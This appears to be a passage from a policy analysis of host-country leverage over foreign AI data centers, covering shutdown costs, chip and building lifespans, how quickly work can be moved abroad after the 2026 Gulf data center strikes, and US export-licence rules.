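Suppose the chips are new and earn $200 million a month. The owner can move 70% of the work in one month and needs 24 months to replace the site. The owner loses $200 million in the first month and $60 million in each of the next 23, a total of $1.58 billion. Three years later, the same chips earn $80 million a month and have 12 months of life left. The owner now loses $80 million in the first month and $24 million in each of the next 11, a total of $344 million.

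The $200 million and the 24 months come from the Carnegie model. The other inputs are assumptions, and changing how much work can move, or how fast, makes a big difference:

| Case | Monthly revenue | Share of work that can move | Months to move it | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | $200m | 70% | 1 | $1.58bn |
| New chips, slow move | $200m | 70% | 6 | $2.28bn |
| New chips, nothing can move | $200m | 0% | – | $4.8bn |
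| 12 months of chip life left | $80m | 70% | 1 | $344m |
| 12 months left, nothing can move | $80m | 0% | – | $960m |

As the chips age, the loss falls to between a fifth and a quarter of what it was. If none of the work can move, the loss is about three times as large. A host with three-year-old chips could have more leverage than one with new chips, but only in an extreme case. If none of the work on the old chips can move, more than about 83% of the work on the new ones would have to be movable within a month.

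The formula also makes two simplifications, one that overstates the loss and one that understates it. First, it holds revenue constant, although revenue falls as the chips age. If revenue fell steadily from $200 million to $80 million over three years, the loss with new chips would be closer to $1.3 billion than $1.58 billion. Second, the 24 months cover only the time until the replacement site runs its first chips. If that site then filled up at an even pace over another year, the owner would lose about $360 million more.

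### What the formula leaves out

The formula's biggest omission is the next generation of chips. In the case with 12 months of chip life left, the formula counts no losses after the first year. But the owner may have planned to install new chips at the site then, and its replacement site won't open for another 12 months. By the Carnegie estimate, a year's delay to a new site costs about $550 million. Adding that to the $344 million gives almost $900 million, more than half the loss with new chips. This sum is rough, because the Carnegie figure is for a whole new project and not a refresh. But it suggests that the host's leverage may never disappear completely, and may grow again once new chips are installed.

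A host's leverage over a large campus may never become weak, because the chips there are not all the same age. Under the reported terms of 2025, the UAE could buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips every year. Suppose an operator replaces a quarter of a site's chips each year, and that a site filled with chips of a single age would earn $200 million a month in their first year, $160 million in their second, $120 million in their third and $80 million in their fourth. Under the same assumptions about moving and rebuilding, shutting the mixed-age site would cost its owner about $1 billion just after each yearly delivery. That is less than the peak for a site full of new chips, but it would recur every year. The lasting dependence that Brookings fears seems most likely on a campus like this.

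The formula also assigns no cost to spare capacity elsewhere. Suppose an operator has ten identical sites, each 70% busy, and loses one of them. Moving 70% of that site's work raises the load on the other nine to about 75%, which is manageable if the idle chips aren't needed for busy hours. An operator with only two sites would need 119% of the remaining site's capacity, so it would have to rent chips from a competitor, perhaps for about as much as its own customers pay. The moved work would then earn almost nothing, and the loss would approach the $4.8 billion in the table. The same threat is therefore much more dangerous to a small operator than to a large one.

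Rebuilding costs are missing too. The owner has to pay for another building, and for another set of chips if the host won't let it take the old ones away.

The formula also leaves out the taxes, reputation and future chips that the host would put at risk. The Carnegie model gives an idea of how much a country loses by seeming risky to investors. In the model, a long war drops the UAE from first to sixth place among the ten countries, because it causes a year's delay, raises construction costs by 20% and adds yearly insurance worth 1% of the capital cost. A host that shut down one operator's site could expect lenders and insurers to ask for extra protection on every later project. Losing access to new chips would hurt the host most when the existing ones are nearly worn out, which is also when it has the least leverage.

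### When a threat is credible

A threat has to be large enough to worry the owner, and the host has to be willing to carry it out. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan examines a case where a smaller country seemed to have an ideal threat. Between 2022 and 2024, the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, from selling some of its equipment to China. The Dutch could in theory have threatened to withhold machines that the American chip industry cannot replace. Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior officials from both governments.

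The United States could have restricted ASML's exports early with a rule that applies American export law to foreign goods made with American technology. The former American officials said they held back for a time mostly to keep good relations with allies, and none cited fear of Dutch retaliation. ASML depends on American parts and software, so a Dutch embargo would have wrecked the Netherlands' most important technology company.

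Dylan concludes that a middle power has leverage only if it meets three conditions:

1. It controls something the leading power cannot easily replace.
2. Losing that thing would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand retaliation for long enough to matter.

The evidence is one case and a small set of interviews, and a host that threatens a foreign operator doesn't put a national champion at risk in the same way. But the conditions are still useful for thinking about data centers, and all of them change with time. A site is hardest to replace when its chips are new and other data centers are full. The host can withstand retaliation longest just after a delivery, because it won't need more chips for a while.

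The comparison of costs is unfavorable to the host if it wants to pressure the American government. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026. A loss of $1.58 billion is about a quarter of one percent of that. At a site ten times as large, the loss would be nearly $16 billion. That would get attention in Washington, and the operator would probably struggle to find capacity elsewhere for so much work.

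The owner will also discount the threat if it doubts the host will carry it out. If it puts the chance of a shutdown at one in ten, a threatened loss of $1.58 billion justifies at most about $158 million in concessions. The owner has good reason for doubt, because once it has refused, closing the site permanently would gain the host nothing and leave it worse off. A government might still close it to avoid looking weak, or in a crisis so serious that future chips no longer mattered.

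A threat of a short interruption is easier to believe. In the example with new chips, a one-month power cut costs the operator $200 million because it has no time to move its work. The host loses a month of taxes and can call the cut a grid problem. It can then restore the power and offer to negotiate. But the operator might then keep its movable work elsewhere, so another month-long cut would cost it only $60 million.

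## How long chips and buildings stay valuable

The worked example assumed that chips earn 60% less after three years and that the operator retires them after four. If chips stay valuable for longer, a host can threaten their owner for longer. Estimates of how long an AI chip lasts range from one to nine years, partly because people measure different things. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks. Its accounting life is the period over which the owner spreads the purchase price in its accounts. Its economic life ends when the owner would earn more by switching it off or replacing it with a newer one.

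Economic life matters most for bargaining because a shutdown costs the owner future earnings, and that loss is the same whether or not accountants have written the chip down to zero.

### Chips rarely wear out first

Sayers (2026), in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, says the chips last one to three years because they run hot, run constantly and get little maintenance. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces the claim to a single post from 2024 that quoted an unnamed architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

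Delta, an American research cluster, ran 448 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 895 days and 608 of the newer H100s for 146 days. Its staff had to replace six chips in all, or 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year. A much-quoted failure rate of 9% a year comes from Meta, which had 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. But that rate counts interrupted jobs rather than replaced chips, and a restart fixes most memory errors.

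Cloud companies also keep chips for a long time. Google retired its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after that chip's launch, and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight. Zeoli reports that chip failure was not the reason in either case. The evidence is weaker for recent hardware, since 146 days is a short test and nobody has yet run the newest, much denser racks for six years.

If 0.82% of chips fail each year, a government that seized 50,000 H100s would lose only about 400 a year, so a shortage of spare chips would not stop the site quickly. Pumps, power supplies and network equipment also fail.

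### What operators assume in their accounts

A company that buys $1 billion of servers and spreads the cost over six years records an expense of about $167 million a year. Over three years, the annual expense would be $333 million, and the company's reported profits would be much lower. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean 2026) lists the periods that large operators use, taken from their latest annual reports. CoreWeave, the smallest of them, specialises in renting out AI chips.

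| Company | Accounting life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, or five for some equipment | Cut some equipment from six to five years in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | Raised from four to six years in July 2022 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated in its 2025 report |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Raised most servers to 5.5 years in January 2025 |
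| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five to six years in January 2023 |

None of the companies reports AI chips separately, so the figures cover ordinary servers too. The date of Microsoft's change comes from Hudson Labs, a financial research company.

On the same day, Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for servers in its accounts and Meta lengthened its own. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* quotes Amazon's reason as the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The change added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation in 2025, while Meta's change reduced its depreciation by $2.92 billion. Both companies buy huge numbers of AI servers and still disagreed, so accounting lives are a loose guide to how long chips stay useful.

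Some investors think all these depreciation periods are too long. Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, puts the chips' real life at two to three years. According to the National Law Review, he estimated that using this shorter period could cut the big cloud companies' reported earnings by more than $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years based on how long they have seen chips last and how heavily they use them. Fortune (2026) reports a similar criticism from the investment manager Chris Brightman, who contrasts AI hardware with steel mills and rail tracks, which their owners depreciated over 40 to 45 years.

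The accounting professor Shivaram Rajgopal thinks both sides mix up separate questions. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026), he argues that old chips that still work do not prove that the accounting is right or that buying them was a good investment. Such chips do show that their owner still has something of value to lose.

### What old chips still earn

Rental prices are the best public evidence of how long chips stay valuable. Amazon's cloud business began renting out the A100 chip in 2020 at $4.10 an hour. Six years later it rents for between $1.02 and $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Zeoli estimates that power and space for an A100 cost about $0.40 an hour, so it still brings in roughly three times what it costs to run.

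The H100's rental price fell faster and then partly recovered. The chip rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 and about $3.60 in early 2025. One-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 but rose to $2.35 by March 2026. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a rate of $2.74 in an index of actual transactions and a median advertised price of $3.53.

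Zeoli also works out what one H100 earns over six years. The buyer pays $40,000 in late 2023 for the chip and its share of the server and network, and keeps the chip busy 70% of the time. The figures for the last three years assume the rent stays at $2.35. The right-hand column, added here, shows what the owner would lose per chip if a host shut the site for good at the start of that year and none of the work could move elsewhere.

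| Year of use | Cash earned after running costs | Cash still to come at the start of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $101,000 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $68,500 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $50,700 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $36,000 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $12,000 |

The chip pays for itself in about 17 months. By the start of the fourth year, the owner has a little over a third as much to lose as on the first day. The implied rent has fallen by 59% since the first year, almost exactly the drop used in the worked example. But this buyer started at the peak of a shortage. At the A100's slower rate of decline, the rent would fall by about 45% over three years.

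The chips probably stay useful for longer than the example assumed. If three-year-old chips have 36 months of useful life left instead of 12, closing the site would cost the owner about $630 million, not $344 million. That is 40% of the loss with new chips, so the host's leverage would fade more slowly than in the example.

Resale prices would be a useful check, but Rajgopal calls the market for used AI chips thin. In *The Second Contract*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports that operators rarely move installed racks. It also reports that loan agreements at three AI cloud companies, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, forbid them to sell the servers in the ordinary course of business. An owner in a dispute therefore can't count on selling the machines, so an installed chip has little value elsewhere. As in the printing-press example, this increases what a host can extract.

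### Whether power or chips are scarcer

In *AI Chip Lifespans*, published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Mihir Kshirsagar examines Nvidia's claim that chips pass down a chain of users, from training AI models to inference and later to general scientific computing. He says this would justify an economic life of five or six years only if there were enough buyers for old chips, new chips arrived no faster than those buyers could absorb the old ones, and rental prices showed strong demand.

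He doubts all of it. Nvidia's data center revenue exceeds $115 billion a year, far more than the likely buyers of used chips could spend. A new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months and does more work per watt. An operator with a fixed supply of electricity therefore has to choose between running old chips and giving their power to new ones that earn several times as much. Once the gap is large enough, he argues, the old chip isn't worth running.

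In December 2025 he cited rents of $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, and concluded that they barely covered running costs. He gave no figure for those costs, and both rents are well above Zeoli's figure of $0.40. H100 rents have also risen since then, which further weakens his evidence.

The argument about electricity holds despite this objection, because a chip can earn several times its running cost and still be a poor use of scarce power. In late November 2026, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, at $9.52 an hour. Suppose that one B200 needs as much power as two H100s. At October's transaction price, the two H100s together earn $5.48 an hour, so the B200 earns about $4 an hour more from the same electricity. At 70% use, that comes to roughly $25,000 a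 year, which the operator has to weigh against the price of the new chip. This comparison is rough because the two rents come from different measures.

It does suggest a much smaller gap than the one Kshirsagar cites, in which Blackwell chips are about 25 times as efficient. That figure may be right for some kinds of work, but customers would be unlikely to pay $2.74 for an H100 if it were right for all of them.

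Operators also need to be able to get the new chips. If chips are scarcer than power, an operator will put new ones in new buildings and leave the old ones running. Much of the evidence from 2026 suggests that this is happening. CoreWeave reported that prices for A100s, H100s and H200s all rose in the same quarter, and in August it signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029, nine years after the chip first went on sale.

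Whether the shortage is of chips or of power matters less to the host than to investors. When chips are scarce, old ones keep earning money, so a shutdown remains expensive for years. When power is scarce, owners retire old chips sooner, but only because the power those chips use has become more valuable, and the host can cut that off too. A host loses most of its leverage when chips and power are both plentiful, as they might be if demand for AI fell sharply.

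### The site outlasts the chips

Computing equipment makes up about 80% of the capital cost of current data centers, according to Bank of America research cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, whose own model uses a somewhat lower 70%. At Alphabet, servers and network equipment made up only about 60% of technical infrastructure at the end of 2025, and land and buildings made up most of the rest, according to its annual report (reproduced by edgar.tools, 2026). The figures are compatible because Alphabet's total includes ordinary data centers and old buildings whose original servers are gone.

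Buildings last several times as long as chips. Amazon's annual report, reproduced by edgar.tools, gives buildings a useful life of up to 40 years. Microsoft used five to 15 years for buildings and improvements in its accounts to June 2026. It has since raised the figure for data centers from 15 to 25 years, based on its operating history and expected use of them, CFO Dive reports. The change also affects how Microsoft classifies future leases, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*, so it is not purely a judgement about how long the buildings will last.

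Neither company gives a separate life for substations or grid connections. The Carnegie model uses a 15-year life for power equipment. The right to draw a given amount of electricity may outlast any particular transformer, depending on the utility contract.

Suppose a building lasts 25 years and its operator buys new chips every five years at the same price. If the building and its power equipment account for 20% of the initial cost, they will account for less than 5% of what the operator spends there over the 25 years. The host has its strongest hold on the building and power equipment, which are the cheapest part of the installation, and its leverage comes from how long they take to replace.

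The wait for a power connection has been getting longer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that large transformers in North America took one year to arrive before the pandemic and now take more than two, sometimes five. GE Vernova, a major maker of gas turbines, is sold out through 2028, so generating power on site only partly avoids the wait. A site that is already connected gains value as the queue grows, even while its chips lose value. The site would lose value again if governments cleared the queues or if operators no longer wanted to build there.

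Rajgopal points out that new chips may need new buildings, more power and different cooling. A hall designed for air-cooled servers could remain structurally sound for decades and still need expensive work to house the next generation of chips. The power connection is more likely to hold its value than the hall.

### Taking the chips or taking the site

A government that captured a data center could use its chips for years, but they would make up a shrinking share of the world's computing capacity. In one of Zeoli's calculations, the number of installed chips worldwide grows by 50% a year. At that rate, a country that seized 5% of the world's chips and got no new ones would have about 1.5% after three years. Its share of computing capacity would fall even faster because newer chips are more powerful. The captured chips could still run hospital software or a published AI model, but they would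 soon give the government little influence in any contest between major powers.

The host could instead take back the site, which is scarce, and offer it to another operator without having to run the old chips itself. This makes a threat of denial more believable, because the host no longer faces years with an idle building. But the new operator would need its own chips and licences for them, and it would have seen the host take the site from the last tenant. A host with many interested companies could make this threat much more easily than one that had struggled to attract its first.

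### Whether each refresh weakens the host

Replacing the chips seems to favour the operator, which can ask for lower taxes or cheaper power in return for installing the next ones at the same site.

But the operator also needs things from the host when it replaces its chips. If the new chips use more electricity or a different kind of cooling, the operator may need a larger grid connection, a new water permit and permission for building work. A host that agreed to poor terms when it was desperate for investment can renegotiate, and by then it may have the better site. The supplier can renegotiate too, by raising its prices or adding security conditions, and the home state can attach its own conditions to the export licences.

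All these demands are weaker because old chips stay useful for years. An operator that dislikes the host's terms can postpone the refresh, keep earning money from its old chips and start building in another country. By Zeoli's figures, an H100 in its fourth year still earns more than a third of what it earned in its first. The operator has to accept two years without revenue only if the host is willing to cut the power. A host that dislikes the supplier's terms can also wait, because its hospitals and companies can keep using the chips already there.

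Delays in replacing chips cost more when power is scarce, because the operator must remove old chips to make room for new ones. Until it does, a valuable power connection supplies machines that earn less than their replacements would. That loss falls mainly on whoever holds the right to the power. An operator that holds this right under a long contract has good reason to settle with the host. But if a state utility can reassign the power when the contract ends, the host can look for a better offer, and the operator may have to match it.

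## How quickly computing work can move to another country

An operator in a dispute with its host country can leave by copying its software and data to another country over a network and abandoning the machines, or it can try to ship the machines out as well. The worked example assumed that 70% of a site's work could move within a month. Some work could move in minutes and some might not move at all, depending more on how many chips are available elsewhere than on network speed.

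### How long copying takes

The time needed to copy something is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A byte has eight bits, so:

transfer time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ network speed in bits per second

An AI model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 2 terabytes (TB) at two bytes per parameter. Another site needs only these parameters to answer requests. To continue training the model, it needs a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training run at one moment. With a common training method, a checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB, because it also holds a more precise copy of each parameter and two running averages. The training text might be 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) of about four bytes each, or 60 TB.

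| What the operator copies | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model for inference | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Training checkpoint | 14 TB | 3 hours | 19 minutes |
| Training text | 60 TB | 13 hours | 80 minutes |
| Large archive of video or customer records | 10,000 TB | 93 days | 9 days |

Transfers rarely reach the full speed of the line, and at half speed they take twice as long. Even then, an operator could send a model and its checkpoint abroad in an afternoon. A very large archive could take weeks or months, so an operator that hasn't copied it in advance may have to leave much of it behind.

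### What holds each kind of work in place

A developer can easily copy a training run to another country but would have trouble finding a cluster there large enough to continue it. Developers already know how to restart training, because faults interrupt it several times a day, as in Meta's run on H100s. If a host cut the power without warning, the developer would lose only the work done since the last checkpoint, provided it kept a copy of that checkpoint abroad. The new site also would not need to be near users. But a big training run needs thousands of chips joined by very fast links, so thirty sites with 1,000 free chips each would be little help to a run that was using 30,000. If no single site had enough free chips, the developer would have to interrupt another project or wait, and it might need some days of engineering to adapt the run to a different cluster.

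Inference for distant users is probably the easiest work to move. A large operator often keeps copies of the same model in several countries, so moving the work can mean little more than sending requests to a different address, and users may not notice. Each copy runs on a small number of chips, so the operator can spread the load over many sites that each have a little spare capacity.

Distance matters for inference that has to be quick. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a site 6,000 kilometres away adds at least 60 milliseconds to each round trip. For a chatbot that takes five seconds to write an answer, that adds about 1% to the wait. A program that consults a model 100 times in a row would take six seconds longer, which might be annoying but tolerable. A fraud check that a bank must finish within 50 milliseconds could not run at that distance, but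 it could run in a nearby country. Mumbai is about 1,900 kilometres from Dubai, so the minimum round trip is around 20 milliseconds. Only part of the work people call latency-sensitive is therefore unable to leave the region. Brookings also gives lower bandwidth costs as a reason for putting inference near users, but higher costs wouldn't stop an operator from moving work in an emergency.

Data residency laws, which require companies to keep certain data inside a country, can stop computing work from moving even when the technology would allow it. Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reports that Gulf states usually apply strict versions of these laws to bank customers' data, and that international banks complain about having to duplicate their systems in each country. After Iran struck data centers in the UAE in March 2026, the country's central bank gave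 banks short-term permission to move some data abroad. No other Gulf state had done the same by March 10. According to Unlock Blockchain, which spoke to banking executives, the central bank considered requests for backup systems abroad on a case-by-case basis and did not permanently change its policy.

A host government can waive its data residency law if moving work abroad would keep it running, and enforce the law when it wants the work to stay. The law also stops companies from preparing to move, since they may not be allowed to keep a backup abroad. But most of the data it covers belongs to the host's own banks, patients and ministries, so cutting power to those machines would hurt the host's citizens before it hurt the United States. A foreign developer that uses the site to train models or serve users on other continents may hold very little of this data.

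### Whether another site has room

The copied work needs free chips, with power and cooling to run them, and in 2026 these were hard to find. H100 rents have risen since October 2025, which suggests that few of the chips were idle. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with Amazon's cloud business, says in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity is. The rents are better evidence, because Copie's company benefits when Amazon builds more. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026, but Copie expects the returns in two to four years, and capacity that opens in 2028 would not help an operator that lost a site today.

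Operators can make room by postponing work that isn't urgent. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (Cruzes, 2026) reviews research on scheduling computing work to reduce carbon emissions, which is some of the better evidence on how flexible the work is. Google found that it could delay less urgent jobs until electricity was cleaner without reducing the total work done. Moving work between places had more limited benefits. A large study by Sukprasert and colleagues found that limits on delay, full data centers and regulation kept achievable carbon savings well below the theoretical maximum, and that simple rules for moving work captured most of the achievable savings.

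Those studies are about whether moving computing work is worthwhile to lower emissions. They probably understate how much work an operator could move if it were about to lose a site, because it would then accept slower answers and higher costs that it wouldn't accept just to save some carbon. However urgent the move, though, the operator would still be limited by the number of spare chips elsewhere.

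Spare capacity may become easier to use as inference grows, because an operator can split inference among small amounts of spare capacity at many sites, while a large training run needs a single large block. Brookings cites a 2025 projection by the consultancy McKinsey that inference will use more energy than training from 2027. But it also cites a report from the Electric Power Research Institute and the research group Epoch AI that found the trend unclear, since more demand for AI could also lead developers to train larger models.

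### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, separate groups of data centers that are meant to back each other up. According to the company's first full notice, preserved in Pingoru's outage log *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), drones struck two facilities in the UAE directly, and another landed close to one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage. Two of the UAE region's three zones were badly impaired. The third kept working, but some of its services had trouble because they depended on the other two.

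Many customers had prepared for a fire or a power failure in one zone. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the standard recovery plans failed when two zones went down at once. Customers were responsible for their own backups in other regions, and some had none. AWS told customers to restore systems from remote backups, redirect traffic, and consider moving to the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region.

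Companies that could follow this advice recovered quickly. *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon*, by the news site EnterpriseAM, reports that the ride-hailing app Careem, the delivery app Talabat and several financial services were running again within days, as companies moved to AWS facilities elsewhere. EnterpriseAM also had to move, and its staff restored missing material by hand from their own computers. According to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), the software company had a limited version of its service working by the evening of March 2, which customers could connect to but not use to change their settings.

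Banks had a harder time. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app was down for two days, and customers of three other UAE banks also lost access to some digital services (Khan, 2026, *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption*). The strikes are the likely explanation, but the bank didn't give a cause.

The biggest obstacle was that the tools for moving work out of the UAE ran on the same damaged infrastructure as the work itself. A calculation of transfer times would not account for this. In a notice of March 6, reproduced in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* (2026), AWS acknowledged that its backup and migration services were impaired. It was also limiting how many new servers customers could start in the region, so that its basic systems could recover first. Customers could save and retrieve new files, but could reach many older ones only if AWS repaired the buildings.

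In Bahrain, customers had a few weeks to get out. The database company MongoDB runs part of its cloud service on AWS, and MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) records how their options narrowed:

- **March 2:** MongoDB expected databases and backups in Bahrain to keep working. It gave customers in the affected zones the choice of moving, adding machines in another region, or waiting.
- **March 26:** Customers could no longer make changes to their databases in Bahrain. MongoDB now strongly recommended leaving.
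- **April 1:** The databases had stopped working, and customers could neither move them nor use backups stored there. Data that existed only in Bahrain was out of reach.

The first strikes had little or no effect on customers who already kept copies in several regions. Preparation therefore mattered much more than how fast data could be copied after the attack.

AWS's estimates of recovery time also kept growing. On March 2, it expected repairs to take at least a day. On April 30, it expected them to take several months, and 31 services were still disrupted (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*). Just Security reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again in July. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It will give its next update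 on Bahrain in early 2027 (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*).

AWS said that by then most customers had re-established their operations in other regions. This only loosely fits the assumption that 70% of a site's work can move, because a count of customers doesn't measure how much computing each one used. AWS also didn't say how many of them took a month or less.

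The strikes probably cost Amazon less than the length of the outage suggests, because an operator with sites in many countries can keep a customer after losing a building. Amazon suspended billing in the UAE region, Tom's Hardware reports, but customers that moved to an AWS region in Europe kept paying it.

### How far the Gulf case applies to a host's threat

A host government would normally do less physical damage than a drone strike. If it cut the power, the disks would still be intact, and the operator could get its data back after the dispute. In that respect, an operator would lose less than in the Gulf case.

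It also makes leaving look easier than it might be, because the governments wanted the services to survive. AWS said it was working closely with local authorities, and the UAE's central bank relaxed its rules. A hostile government could cut the network cables along with the power, strictly enforce its data residency laws, or forbid local staff to send anything abroad.

The host would also have to decide whether to give a warning. A threat can win a concession only if the operator knows about it, but the operator could then start copying its data at once. Going by the transfer times above, it could get everything except the largest archives out within about a day. A surprise shutdown would trap more data, and the host could then bargain over turning the power back on, but the shutdown would also frighten every other company with data in the country.

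The Gulf case is weakest as evidence about AI chips, because the customers known to have recovered quickly were running apps, websites and payment services. These mostly use ordinary servers, and Amazon has a great many of them. Even so, CIO Insider (2026) reported on March 9 that the big cloud companies were urgently looking for capacity in four Indian cities, particularly for banks. Finding 30,000 linked AI chips at short notice would be much harder.

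The largest AI project in the UAE had hardly any computing work to move. OpenAI expected to take a fifth of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi but had not signed a lease by mid-September 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A tenant that has not signed a lease can take its plans elsewhere without having to move any data.

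### Shipping the chips

An operator that can't find spare chips abroad may want to move its own chips out of the host country. It would then need an empty building with enough power and cooling, and such buildings are also scarce. The host has the most leverage when both chips and buildings are scarce elsewhere, because an operator that can find either one can still leave.

Physically moving the chips would be a large job, but possible. The revenue and rental figures in the Carnegie model imply about 39,000 chips at a 100-megawatt site. Nvidia's GB200 racks hold 72 chips each and weigh about 1.4 tonnes, so the site would contain roughly 540 racks weighing more than 700 tonnes in total. Technicians would have to shut them down, drain the coolant, disconnect the cables and pack everything for the journey. At an assumed pace of 20 racks a day, this would take about four weeks. Freight, customs,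 installation and testing would take more time.

Suppose the move takes three months and the chips earn nothing in that time. If new chips earn $200 million a month, the owner loses $600 million in revenue and also pays for the move. In the worked example, a permanent shutdown cost $4.8 billion if none of the work could move and a replacement site took 24 months. Shipping the chips would save the owner about $4 billion, but only if a building with power were already available. If the owner had to build one, the chips would sit in storage for most of those two years, losing value as they would have in the host country.

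Moving old chips can be worthwhile too. By Zeoli's estimates, an H100 at the start of its fourth year can still bring in $36,000 after running costs. Three idle months during a move would cost its owner about $3,000. The owner might still prefer to leave it behind and spend the money on newer chips, particularly if the destination data center was short of power.

Moving machines is much harder if the host objects. Data can leave through a cable in minutes or hours, but 540 racks have to go through a port or airport that the host controls. Customs officers can ask for more documents, a tax office can claim unpaid duties, or a court can freeze the equipment at the request of a local creditor. The government can also forbid the export. The home state may have to approve the move too, because sending advanced American chips to a third country can require an American re-export licence.

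Individual chips are harder to stop. Brookings notes that H100s and H200s are portable enough to smuggle, unlike Cerebras's WSE-3, a processor the size of a dinner plate. But an owner can't move a whole data center's chips out in suitcases, and a listed company would be reluctant to smuggle its own property.

The host could threaten to hold the chips at the border. This threat falls somewhere between denial and capture, since the host would only have to store the machines, not run them. By the same estimates, 10,000 H100s at the start of their fourth year would be worth up to $360 million in future earnings to an owner with somewhere else to put them. Holding the chips would do the host little harm at first, since an operator that has begun packing has already decided to leave. It would hurt the host later, when other companies asked for guarantees that they could take their equipment home.

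Hosts don't always stop equipment from leaving. Foreign oil companies, for example, moved drilling rigs out of Canada, but they had built those rigs to move from one well to the next. Liquid-cooled data centers aren't designed to be moved, and packing the first hundred racks would take the owner about a week, which would give the host time to notice.

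## Export licences and other controls held by the home state

If a host government keeps an operator's chips, the home state can still respond through export controls. American export law applies to advanced chips after they leave the United States, and even to chips that have never been there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, issues the licences. It can punish companies that help the host government use the chips and hold back the next delivery, though it cannot stop a foreign government from seizing a data center.

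### How American law applies to a chip abroad

An export takes a chip out of the United States, and a re-export takes it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer gives the chip a new user or a new use within the same country, so it can happen without anyone touching the machine. Whether any of these needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination, the user and the purpose. Conditions on the purpose, called end-use controls, generally apply only to a company that knows about the forbidden use or knows that it is very likely.

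Most of Nvidia's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a law covering only shipments from the United States would miss a chip that goes straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. The foreign direct product rule fills this gap by applying American law to foreign-made items if certain American technology, software or factory equipment was used to make them. Nearly all advanced AI chips meet this condition. The version of the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* covers such chips going to "any location worldwide".

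A chip can be subject to American law without needing a licence. If a Finnish company sells its H100s to another Finnish company, American law covers the sale but currently doesn't require a licence, unless the buyer has a Chinese parent company or plans a forbidden use. The United States can change that by adding a country, a company or a use to its lists, and the change then applies to chips already abroad.

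### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it while the government collects comments. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027.

The rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because the bureau sees a higher than normal risk that chips there will be diverted to unauthorised users. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting colleagues. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence, as long as someone reports the shipment. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also restores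 licence requirements for three older groups of countries. One of these groups has long included Saudi Arabia and most of its neighbours, although the United States lifted its restrictions on chip sales to the UAE in July 2026.

A separate control applies everywhere in the world. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data center that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. The same goes for subsidiaries of such companies. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so:

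TPP of one H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

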